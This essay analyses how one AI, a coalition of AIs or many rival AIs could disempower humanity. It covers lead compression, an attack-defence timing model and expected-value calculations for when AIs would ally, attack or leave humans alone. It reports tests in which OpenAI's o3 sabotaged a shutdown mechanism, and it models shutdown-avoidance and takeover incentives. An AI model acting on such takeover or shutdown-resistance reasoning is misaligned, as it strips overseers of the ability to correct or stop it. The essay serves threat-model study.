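# One AI, a coalition of AIs, or many rival AIs: how each could come to hold power over humanity

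## What do the single-AI, coalition and many-AI scenarios describe?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could come to hold more power than humanity in three ways. In the single-AI scenario, one system, running as many thousands of coordinated copies, gets so far ahead that no government or rival AI can stop it. In the coalition scenario, several AI systems from different companies agree to act together and overpower humanity, which none of them could have done alone. In the many-AI scenario, many systems compete with one another while running companies, ministries and armies. They have no common plan and none of them wins, but people lose influence over the overall direction of events.

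In all three scenarios, people lose their say in the decisions that shape society. They might still vote, own houses and go to work, but what factories make, which laws the police enforce and who gets land and electricity would no longer depend on what people wanted. People have a say today partly through hard power, the ability to compel others through weapons, soldiers, police or control of what they need to live. They also have leverage, which is what one party can withhold from another, or the harm it can do, if they fail to agree. For example, workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. If AIs did the work and ran the weapons, humans could lose both hard power and leverage.

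Disempowerment means that nearly all humans, together, lastingly lose the ability to decide society's course. A dictator who ruled through obedient AI would also take power from almost everyone, but that is a separate danger because a human would still be deciding.

### Disempowerment, extinction and takeover

People can lose power without dying out, and without a single AI ruling them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compares this to the position of chimpanzees. No single human or institution rules the world, and humans constantly compete with one another, but chimpanzees are still powerless, and people decide whether their forest is cut down. Carlsmith is answering an assumption he often meets, that the danger must come from one AI that dominates everything. He thinks the human position becomes "tenuous"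 once nearly all of the most capable systems seek power in ways nobody intended and also control most scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition depends on how many AIs there are.

Carlsmith is cautious about a broader version of this comparison, in which chimpanzees lost out because humans are more intelligent. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. The comparison therefore shows that a species can be powerless even when the species that dominates it is not united, but it is weak evidence that this will happen to humans.

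AI takeover is a slightly different idea from disempowerment. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) defines it as a scenario in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are not desirable by human standards. Suppose that AIs gained legal rights, earned most of the world's wealth over some decades and came to fill most high offices, while people lived well. This would be disempowerment, because humans would have lost the ability to set society's course. It would also be a takeover only if people could not endorse the AIs' goals. Carlsmith also does not assume that humans should always keep power. He limits his worry to disempowerment that AI systems impose on people who have lost control of them.

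### Misaligned goals and the pull towards power

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers or society intended. Clarke and Martin distinguish two types of misalignment. In outer misalignment, developers train the system towards the wrong target, and it learns that target faithfully. For example, a system rewarded for reducing reported crime might suppress crime reports. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different goal, such as avoiding being shut down, because pursuing that goal happened to coincide with good scores in training. Correlated misalignment is when several systems become misaligned in similar ways at the same time, which might happen because companies train their systems similarly.

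A wrong goal is not necessarily dangerous. The worry about power also depends on a hypothesis, stated by Carlsmith, that agents that plan and understand their situation well enough will by default have reason to gain and keep power, because power helps them achieve their other goals. A system trying to cure a disease and one trying to raise a share price would both do better with more computing power and with nobody able to switch them off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. Clarke and Martin grant that some objectives and some ways of training would give a system no incentive to seek influence.

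### Seven published scenarios

Clarke and Martin sort seven well-known takeover stories by speed, the number of AIs that take over, and the kind of misalignment. Speed means whether AI abilities jump suddenly, far faster than past progress would suggest. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts.

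| Scenario | Speed | AIs that take over | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Fast | One | Outer or inner |
| Flash economy | Fast | Many | Outer |
| What failure looks like, part 1 | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story | Slow | Many | Outer |
| Production Web | Slow | Many | Outer, more severe |
| What failure looks like, part 2 | Slow | Many | Inner |
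| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage | Slow | One | Outer or inner |

A decisive strategic advantage, in the last row, is a lead in technology and resources large enough to allow complete world domination. The speed of AI progress does not determine how many AIs take over. One AI takes over after a sudden jump in the first row and after gradual progress in the last, while the flash economy has a sudden jump and many AIs. The stories also differ over the point of no return, the moment after which humans can no longer regain control even if they notice they have lost it. The brain-in-a-box story has a fairly clear one, when the system's abilities increase very quickly, but Part 1 of "What failure looks like" has none.

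The classification allows only two values for the number of AIs, so it counts a coalition as "many". The AIs of the flash economy agree to divide up the Earth so as not to fight one another, and those of the Production Web make no such pact, yet both scenarios have the same entry. A coalition differs from many unallied AIs in how the AIs cooperate or conflict. Clarke and Martin list this among the further variables that matter, but leave its effects for later work.

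### Singletons and multipolar worlds

The two-way division owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) features the opposite case, the multipolar scenario, which the AI Alignment Forum's entry *Multipolar Scenarios* defines as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) still uses this division, contrasting futures in which one system controls everything with futures in which several persist in a more or less stable equilibrium.

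Bostrom's term "singleton" covers much more than a single AI. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine would all qualify. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal state does. It may not need a ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count them together as one agency. He also imagines a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough agents follow the code and can check that others do too, holdouts gain by joining, and the code spreads until it governs everyone.

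A group of AIs under a binding agreement can be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but the agreement must let the group stop any member that breaks the terms, hold off every outsider, and settle who controls what. A pact that each member keeps only while it benefits doesn't qualify, even if its members are at peace. The reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses a looser standard, under which humanity forms a singleton if it behaves roughly like a coherent agent. By either standard, an AI coalition could overpower humanity without ever being a singleton if it held together for the takeover and then split over how to divide what it had gained.

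In the many-AI scenario, power is divided among many systems that have no common plan, and none of them dominates. "Multipolar" is a broader term, since the forum's definition, taken literally, also covers coalitions. The term is often taken to imply a balance of power, in which no actor can defeat the others because they can resist it singly or jointly, but a world with many AIs can later become a world with one.

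### Are a million copies one AI or many?

All three scenarios assume that AIs can be counted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), by two legal scholars and a philosopher, uses a story set in 2030 to show how quickly counting fails. A home assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. It creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents to probe the neighbourhood. Three months later, the FBI visits the household because it has been using a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the original assistant and its copies were eighteen agents or one, and whether the small agents, which no longer exist, count separately or as parts of the others.

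Philosophers have proposed many units for counting AIs. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six framings of an AI self: the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), the single running instance, the collective, the lineage, the character, and the whole system, including the tools and memory around the model. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) weigh two options in more detail. One counts a mind for each instance in which a stable persona appears, and the other counts all instances of a model that show the same persona as one mind. Grouping instances is problematic because nothing psychological connects them, and two running at the same time can hold contradictory beliefs. Counting by instance is also odd, because minds would then begin and end with each period of activity while the underlying machinery persists. Beckmann and Butlin treat the evidence as preliminary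 and leave the question open.

We can determine who holds power without knowing how many minds there are. Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals, judged from behaviour, whether or not anything is conscious. They give the example of twins, Anna and Betty, under a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law must treat them as two agents. But if both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and sign over her property before a court can seize it. Only a joint penalty works in that case, so the law has to treat the twins as a single agent.

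A million copies of a model are one AI, on this approach, if they all have the goal of reaching the same state of the world, whichever copy brings it about. Shutting down a few thousand would then hardly matter to the rest, except as a loss of strength. But identical copies can also be rivals if their goals are what philosophers call indexical, meaning that a goal counts as achieved only if the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro, for example, is not satisfied when a friend gets to the top. If a million copies each have the goal of controlling the computing power themselves, they have strong reason to fight one another, even though their weights and the wording of their goal are identical.

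Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, as evidence of which kind of goal real systems have. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added that the machine held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown, resistance rose in the models that had already shown it. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that at least some models extend their concern to copies. The evidence is thin, because the effect was comparatively small, the models are now old, and the added sentence may have raised resistance just by making the shutdown more prominent.

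What counts as a single AI already has practical consequences. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because models that try to avoid shutdown pose a safety risk. As Arbel and colleagues observe, this promise can reassure a system only if the stored weights carry its goals. If the agent is a conversation or a swarm with a shared memory, keeping the weights does not preserve it. Nobody can yet determine a system's goals directly from its weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

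### A test for telling the three apart

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether the systems share goals, whether they can make agreements that no member can profitably break, and whether one would act against another if it stood to gain.

Copies that share goals and would not turn on each other count as one AI, however many are running. Systems with different goals are a coalition if they can make binding agreements not to attack each other. If such agreements would not hold and each system would act against the others given the chance, the many-AI scenario applies, and any peace comes from a balance of power. Systems from different companies that happen to share goals are harder to classify. They would have little to fight over, but they would have to discover that they agree before they could coordinate. Until then they are many AIs with correlated misalignment, and once they start to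 coordinate they are a coalition with very little to bargain about.

The answers can change over time. Copies of a model become less alike as they gather different memories and updates, and a coalition may break up after it wins. The answers can also depend on the issue. Suppose two copies of one model negotiate a sale, one for the buyer and the other for the seller. They count as two AIs on the question of price, because they are working toward opposite outcomes. But if both would also rather not be replaced by a newer model, and neither minds which of them prevents it, they count as one AI on that issue.

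## What decides whether one AI pulls ahead of all the others?

An AI needs a decisive strategic advantage to take over alone, and nobody knows how large a lead would give it one. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) defines the term strictly, requiring the leader to have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. An AI with such an advantage might never use it, or might try to and fail.

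In one well-known story of how a single system could get that far ahead, its abilities jump suddenly. In another, it starts with an ordinary lead in a crowded field.

### The sudden story and the slower one

In the sudden, "brain-in-a-box" scenario, one project builds an AI that can do AI research, in a world that otherwise looks much like today's. The AI improves its own design, and each improved version finds the next improvements faster, until the system far exceeds people at every task. Rival projects are still running ordinary models at that point, so no other AI is capable enough to hold it back. Competition plays only a small part, though a race may have led the developer to hurry its safety work.

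Bostrom gave a numerical example, quoted by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, of how fast progress in the last stretch can make an ordinary lead decisive. In it, a project needs twelve months to take its AI from human level to strong superintelligence, and it starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. It takes nine months to reach a crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself and the rest takes only three months. The leader therefore finishes in month twelve, while the rival reaches the crossover point in month fifteen.

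In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one AI could win even without a sudden jump. He starts from his opponents' assumption that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, with many projects trading with, copying and stealing from one another. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. No country ever got thirty years ahead of its rivals, because several always led together and kept each other in check. But if progress runs ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of roughly four months to three years would be equivalent to thirty years.

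In Kokotajlo's story, the leading AI companies stop sharing their discoveries once AI begins to speed up research. Investors or governments pay their bills, so they don't have to sell everything they invent. Each company combines the world's public research with its own secret discoveries. The company with the most secrets can therefore draw on more knowledge than anyone else, even though the rest of the world together discovers far more. This company begins a year ahead of the second project. Leaks, spies and sales cut its lead to six months, but research now moves so fast that six months may be enough to take over the world. If the company's AI is misaligned, the AI may take over instead of the company.

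Kokotajlo put the chance that some project or AI would gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more, if AI progress follows this general pattern. However, his last step overstates the six-month lead. He equates it with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but at ten to a hundred times the speed, six months is equivalent to 5 to 50 years. Much of that range is below his own thirty-year standard.

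Whether one AI pulls ahead also depends on secrecy. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo argues that a company leaks less than an entire economy and would need to keep its secrets for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

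### How much is a three-month lead worth?

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explained that he had confused two measures of a lead: how many ideas the leader has that its rival lacks, and how long the rival will need to get to where the leader is now.

If AI makes research ten times faster, a three-month lead equals thirty months of progress at the old pace. This effect, which can be called lead compression, is why a modest lead might become decisive. But the lead stays at three months only if the rival speeds up three months after the leader does. If copying and the spread of ideas speed up as much as research does, the rival gets faster at the same moment as the leader, and the lead shrinks to days.

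Kokotajlo compares the first case to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but if the second car entered three seconds behind, it is still three seconds behind at full speed. Public discoveries, which help everyone at once, are like a strong wind blowing on both cars. If most of the acceleration comes from the wind, the distance grows only slightly and the second car is soon a fraction of a second behind.

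The less companies share their discoveries, the further the leader can pull ahead. Suppose company B is three months behind company A when research speeds up tenfold, so B's private work speeds up three months after A's. Public discoveries help both companies immediately, while private discoveries help only the company that makes them. During those three months, A gains ground in proportion to the share of progress that companies keep private.

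| Share of progress kept private | A's lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Time B needs to reach A's present position |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 3 months |
| 30% | 11.1 | About 34 days |
| 10% | 5.7 | About 17 days |
| None | 3 | About 9 days |

After his correction, Kokotajlo concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. But he still thought that faster progress shortens the lead an AI would need, and that a single corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. In the later discussion, he added that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which will not speed up as much as AI research, though he was unsure whether this would be enough to preserve a lead.

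The speed-up so far is much smaller than tenfold. The best current estimate comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance may account for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. At that pace, a three-month lead is worth about six months of earlier progress. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so the same lead could be worth between 3.3 and 8.7 months.

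Outsiders can't fully check these figures, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The speed-up may also grow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck or strong diminishing returns. He thinks the trend points to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, perhaps within a year.

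### How far apart are the leading AIs now?

The leading companies are very close. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four companies were within 25 points of one another in March on a ranking in which people compare models' answers. The ranking uses the chess rating scale, on which a 25-point lead means winning about 54 per cent of the time. In early November, Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, reported 60 points for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 59 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on an index of test results. Later that month, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, showed Anthropic and OpenAI level on another score.

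Leads have also become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 led one capability index for about a year after its release in March 2023. As of July 2026, no later model had led for much more than three months, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how fast abilities spread beyond the leading companies. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen.

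The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the area most relevant to an attack by one AI on another. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimated that open models trailed by six to seven months in this area, compared with the average of four months that Epoch AI measured for general ability since January.

All these comparisons use public models. A company may reach a given level privately long before it releases anything, as Raschka notes, so the true gaps could be larger, or the companies could rank in a different order.

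In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) accepts that the top companies are within a few months of one another, but warns that if AI enormously speeds up AI research, the same few months will separate systems of very different ability. If a company is a few months ahead when AI becomes as useful for research as people are, Cotra sees a good chance that it would soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'. The earlier calculation shows that, for this to happen, the company would have to make most of its progress from discoveries its competitors cannot use, for example by keeping its best system for internal work.

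### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

A lead decides the outcome only if it lasts long enough for the leader to use it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein turn this idea into a model of two AIs that seek power and can improve themselves. The first tries to disable the second as soon as it can, and the second tries to protect itself. The model has four parameters, all measured in time:

- Takeoff time runs from an AI's creation until it is operating freely and can plan an attack or a defence. This is a narrower meaning of "takeoff" than the usual one.
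- Lag time is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long the first AI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the second AI needs, after takeoff, to protect itself.

Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, its attack is ready after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AI's defence is ready after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so one AI prevails if

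attack time < lag time + defence time.

In the model, the length of takeoff makes no difference, whether it is two weeks or ten years, as long as it is the same for both AIs. This conflicts with Bostrom's example, in which a fast final stretch makes the lead decisive. The two differ because the model assumes that an attack always succeeds if it comes before the defence is complete and always fails afterwards. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of takeoff would matter if the chance of success also depended on how much stronger the attacker was.

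Nobody knows these times exactly, so the model can treat each as a normal distribution. Suppose lag time averages 15 days, attack time 30 and defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The first AI's margin is lag plus defence minus attack, which averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days. If the three times are independent, their variances add up to 9 + 1 + 9 = 19, so the margin has a standard deviation of about 4.36 days. The first AI wins only if its margin is above zero, which is about 2.75 standard deviations above the average and has a probability of about 0.003.

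Now suppose that lag time averages 60 days, attack time 6 and defence time 3, with standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. The average margin is 57 days, with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the first AI is practically certain to win. The second AI builds its defence as quickly as before, but the attack comes weeks before it starts building.

The extreme probabilities come partly from the narrow ranges. If the standard deviation of attack time in the first example were 15 days instead of 3, the first AI's chance of winning would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 22 per cent, even with every average unchanged.

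The model also shows why lead compression matters. If better AI makes both attack and defence ten times faster in the first example but the lag stays at 15 days, the attack takes 3 days and the defence 0.3, so the first AI almost certainly wins. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 1.5 days, the second AI is as safe as before. Takeoff speed therefore has no direct effect in the model, but it can decide the result if it shortens the attack by a larger factor than the lag.

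People who cannot estimate the times can still rank them. The first AI wins whenever its attack takes less time than the lag alone or the defence alone. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, someone expects the lag to last months and the attack days, with a defence taking about half as long as an attack. This person puts a probability of 0.92 on the orderings in which the first AI is bound to win. In the remaining 0.08, the attack takes longer than the lag and longer than the defence. The first AI could still win some of these cases if the attack takes less time than the two combined, so 0.92 is a minimum.

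### What if the AIs can choose whether to attack?

In the basic model the first AI always attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI weigh its chances against what it stands to gain or lose. If *p* is the probability of victory, an AI that maximises expected utility attacks when

*p* × value of victory + (1 − *p*) × value of failure > value of not attacking.

Suppose an AI values victory over its rival at 100, leaving the rival alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If a failed attack is worth 45 instead of 0, a chance of just over 9 per cent is enough. If a failed attack is worth 0 but leaving the rival alone is worth 90, the AI needs a chance above 90 per cent.

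Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more to an AI than the alternatives, because a surviving rival could get in its way or later become stronger and attack. They predict that the first AI will usually attack unless failure would bring a heavy penalty, such as retaliation or exclusion from trade. They also predict that the second AI will almost always build a defence, because permanent defeat would be much worse than wasting some effort on a defence it didn't need. The prediction about attacks depends on the AIs having very ambitious goals. An AI with limited goals that it could achieve alongside its rivals would have little reason to risk an attack.

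The second AI could also try to attack first, but it would succeed only if the lag plus its attack time were shorter than the first AI's defence time. In both numerical examples the defence takes 3 days, so an AI that starts 15 or 60 days late would be too slow.

This matters when an AI does not know whether it is ahead. In the second example, with a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, an AI that knows it leads is almost certain to win. If it thinks there is an even chance that it is behind, and it expects its rival to build a defence, its estimated chance of winning falls to about half. An attack against it may also already be under way, which makes defence more attractive. Today's leading companies have nearly equal public models and keep their best systems private, so their AIs might well be unsure which of them was ahead.

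Having more rivals also favours defence. To win, an AI has to defeat every rival before that rival is protected, and it may have to divide its resources between several attacks. An AI with an independent 90 per cent chance of defeating each of ten rivals would have only about a 35 per cent chance of defeating them all. But having many rivals helps defence much less if they share the same weaknesses. If all ten ran on similar chips and software, one undiscovered flaw could expose them together, and the chance of defeating them all would stay close to 90 per cent.

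### What does the model leave out?

The model assumes that the AIs will not bargain. War harms both sides, so two rational opponents could usually both do better by agreeing to the likely outcome without fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that rational opponents may still fight if they have reason to hide their strength or cannot trust each other to keep a promise. Anything the weaker AI concedes makes the stronger one even stronger without removing its reason to attack. This is plausible if the AIs cannot trust each other's promises, but less so if they gain a lot from trade or can check that both are keeping to an agreement.

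The model also leaves out alliances. In it, each AI defends itself alone, although weaker AIs could share warnings and defences. The leader might then have to strike before any of them found a defence that protected them all. Kokotajlo doubts that projects would pool their research effectively, because AI progress depends on a small number of talented people working closely together. He adds that a successful coalition can be counted as just another project. But a coalition winning is a different outcome from one AI winning, so this reply does not support the case for a single AI.

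Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also deliberately set aside the possibility that humans might refuse to build such systems, or might detect and disable them. Their model doesn't fit a conflict between AIs and humans, since people have no takeoff or lag time. But people could intervene while the AIs were preparing to fight each other. A government that discovered a planned attack during thirty days of preparation could disconnect the attacker or warn its targets, so a slow attack is riskier for the attacker than the formula implies.

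The model also leaves out partial victories. An attack either disables the rival for good or achieves nothing, and a completed defence protects against all later attacks. A real attack might destroy half of a rival's computers, leaving it weaker but still able to recover or retaliate. Real defences also become less effective as software changes and attackers find new methods. A series of limited attacks could eventually leave one AI in charge, even if no single attack was decisive.

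Takeoff times may also differ, in which case they no longer cancel out. For example, making an AI safe might slow its development, an effect known as an alignment tax. If the second AI's takeoff takes twenty days longer than the first's, the effect is the same as twenty extra days of lag.

There is some evidence about lag, but little about attack and defence, because no AI has tried to permanently disable all its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use cybersecurity as a guide. Suppose a program has 100 unknown security holes, and an attacker and a defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has closed the attacker's hole is 1 per cent. If the defender closes 90 holes, the chance rises to 90 per cent. Attackers therefore have the advantage when both sides invest little, but defenders may gain it when both invest a lot.

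AI can speed up both cyberattackers and defenders. Epoch AI's newsletter reports that 21 organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Partner organisations had used the model to find and fix flaws before the public could use it. Defenders got this head start only because the company with the strongest system chose to share it, which an AI planning to disable its rivals would not do.

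Given these gaps, the model is more useful for showing which factors matter than for estimating a probability. Lag data alone cannot settle the question, because a three-month lag would be decisive if an attack takes two weeks but might not be if it takes a year.

### Will many AIs eventually become one?

Even if several AIs start out together, small differences between them might grow until one dominates. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, base this argument on how easily software can be copied. A person's intelligence is tied to one brain, but an AI can run as many copies as it has hardware for. A slightly better AI can earn or take more hardware, use it to improve itself, and then gain still more.

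Whether a small advantage grows depends on how an AI's capability affects its rate of improvement. Suppose AI A is 10 per cent more capable than AI B. If both improve by 5 per cent a month, A stays 10 per cent ahead. But if each AI's percentage rate of improvement rises in proportion to its capability, A will be eleven times as capable as B by the time B is ten times as capable as it was at the start. B still reaches each level of capability the same length of time after A. If improvements become harder to find as the AIs advance, the gap in capability can shrink instead.

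A second reason to expect one winner in the end is that even a small yearly risk adds up if the winner could make its control permanent by stopping new rivals from appearing. If the risk of one AI gaining permanent control stayed at 2 per cent a year, the chance of it happening within a century would be about 87 per cent. But if defences improved so much that the risk halved every year from 2 per cent, the total would stay below 4 per cent, however long the AIs competed.

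Takahashi argues that an AI might also gain a temporary advantage by luck, then use it to make the advantage permanent before the others catch up. But Takahashi also suggests that small advantages may matter less than they seem to, because many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If looking one move further ahead requires ten times as much computing power, an AI with twice the computing power of its rival will often be unable to look any further ahead. It would need an overwhelming advantage to be sure of outmanoeuvring the others.

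Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, gives several more reasons why the leader might fail to turn its advantage into control. Rivals only need a way to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to develop than the means to dominate everyone. Some rivals may be working in secret, so the leader can't attack them. A scientific breakthrough also takes time to become usable power. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States didn't test the first atomic bomb until 1945, and having the bomb first did not give it control of the world.

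The nuclear example is weaker evidence than it seems. The United States may have been unable to conquer the world with its few early bombs, but it may also have been unwilling to try. An AI that wanted control above all else might try. Copying an AI also takes far less time than building a bomb, so an AI with enough hardware could use a breakthrough much sooner.

The leader's discoveries can also reach its rivals. Researchers publish ideas or take them to new employers. Competitors can train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Thieves can steal code or model weights. The small gap between closed and open-weight models is consistent with abilities spreading quickly, but it doesn't show how much rivals copied and how much they worked out independently.

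These channels work best while the leader sells its systems. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query, and they learn less from a company that has stopped publishing. A leader that kept its best AI to itself would lose income, and perhaps the support of investors, but it would close off the easiest way for others to catch up. Someone could still steal the model's weights, which could remove most of the lead at once if the thief had enough computing power to run the model. But if the original developer had far more computers, it could run more copies and begin to pull ahead again.

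## Why might AIs with different goals unite against humans?

Several AIs might overpower humanity together even if none of them gets far enough ahead to do it alone. The argument for expecting this starts from the fact that people can switch off any misaligned AI or retrain it to have a different goal, which would keep it from reaching its current one. An AI whose goal is to cover the Earth in laboratories and one whose goal is to accumulate money may have no other interest in common, but both would be better off if people lost that power.

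Two AIs with different goals may each be too weak to remove human control alone. But if one runs a country's computer networks and the other runs its drone factories, they may manage it together. They would then have to divide what they had won and trust each other to respect the division, and most of the dispute about such alliances is over whether they could do this.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that two AIs with different goals are equally strong. Either one acting alone would have a 20% chance of overpowering humanity and taking everything. Together they would have an 80% chance and would split the gains equally. If everything is worth 1, half is worth 0.5 and failure is worth 0, then acting alone has an expected value of 0.2. Acting together has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for each AI, so each doubles its expected gain by agreeing to share.

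The split doesn't have to be equal. Either AI gains from joining if its share is above a quarter, because 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, which is its chance alone. In this simple model, some division suits both whenever their joint chance is higher than the sum of their separate chances. If one AI had a 0.7 chance alone, the other 0.2, and the pair still only 0.8, the stronger would want at least seven-eighths and the weaker at least a quarter, which add up to more than the whole. A coalition therefore appeals most to AIs that are weak individually, while a clear front-runner has little reason to share.

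### What would make an AI refuse to join?

So far the AIs can only attack alone or attack together. Other options, and doubts about the partner, can change the choice:

| Situation | Joint plan, for each AI | Best alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other option | 0.40 | 0.20 (attack alone) | Join |
| Certain reward of 0.3 for informing humans | 0.40 | 0.30 (inform) | Join |
| Same reward, 40% chance that the partner informs first | 0.24 | 0.30 (inform) | Inform |
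| Peaceful existence worth 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 (do nothing) | Leave humans alone |
| 60% chance that the partner takes everything afterwards | 0.16 | 0.20 (attack alone) | Don't join |

A reward for informing can work even when it is smaller than an AI's share of the winnings, because it gives each AI a reason to suspect the other. In the example, a guaranteed reward of 0.3 is enough once an AI thinks there is more than a 25 per cent chance that its partner will inform first. But the AI has to believe that people will pay. If it thinks the chance of payment is 50 per cent, a promised 0.3 is worth only 0.15.

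Some safety researchers want to make such offers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes their reasoning that an AI strong enough to attempt a takeover but unsure of winning might cooperate with people if it had that option. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* applies the idea to AIs that secretly work against their developers. Deals with early ones could help people stop takeover attempts by later, more dangerous AIs.

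How much an AI gains from attacking also depends on how safe it is if it does nothing. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a single AI that receives one unit of reward in every period in which it is running. The AI values each period at 99 per cent of the one before, and people have a 1 per cent chance per period of shutting it down for good. Carrying on peacefully is then worth about 50 units. Seizing control always succeeds in this model and is worth 99 units minus whatever the AI loses in the fight, so the AI attacks unless it would lose more than about 49 units.

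If the risk of shutdown drops to 0.1 per cent, peace is worth about 91 units, and attacking is no longer worthwhile if the AI would lose more than 8 units in the fight. With no risk of shutdown, peace is worth 100 units and the AI never attacks. A less patient AI, which values each period at only 90 per cent of the one before, would not attack at a 1 per cent risk even if it would lose nothing in the fight.

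Saklakov leaves the case of several AIs open, but the two examples can be combined. Assume that an attack, instead of being certain to succeed, has a 0.2 probability of success alone and 0.8 with a partner, that failure is worth zero, and that losses from fighting can be ignored. At a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, attacking alone is worth about 20 units, attacking with a partner about 79, and peace about 50. This AI would leave people alone until it found an ally, then attack. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, it would not attack even with an ally. The allies don't have to divide the benefit, because both can be completely free from shutdown. Two AIs that mainly want to survive would therefore find it easier to agree than two that each want the whole world.

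However, people who make an AI feel secure by almost never shutting it down have nearly given up correcting it. Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists in the model if an AI would lose nothing by attempting a takeover and both sides know it, because people then have reason to shut the AI down first.

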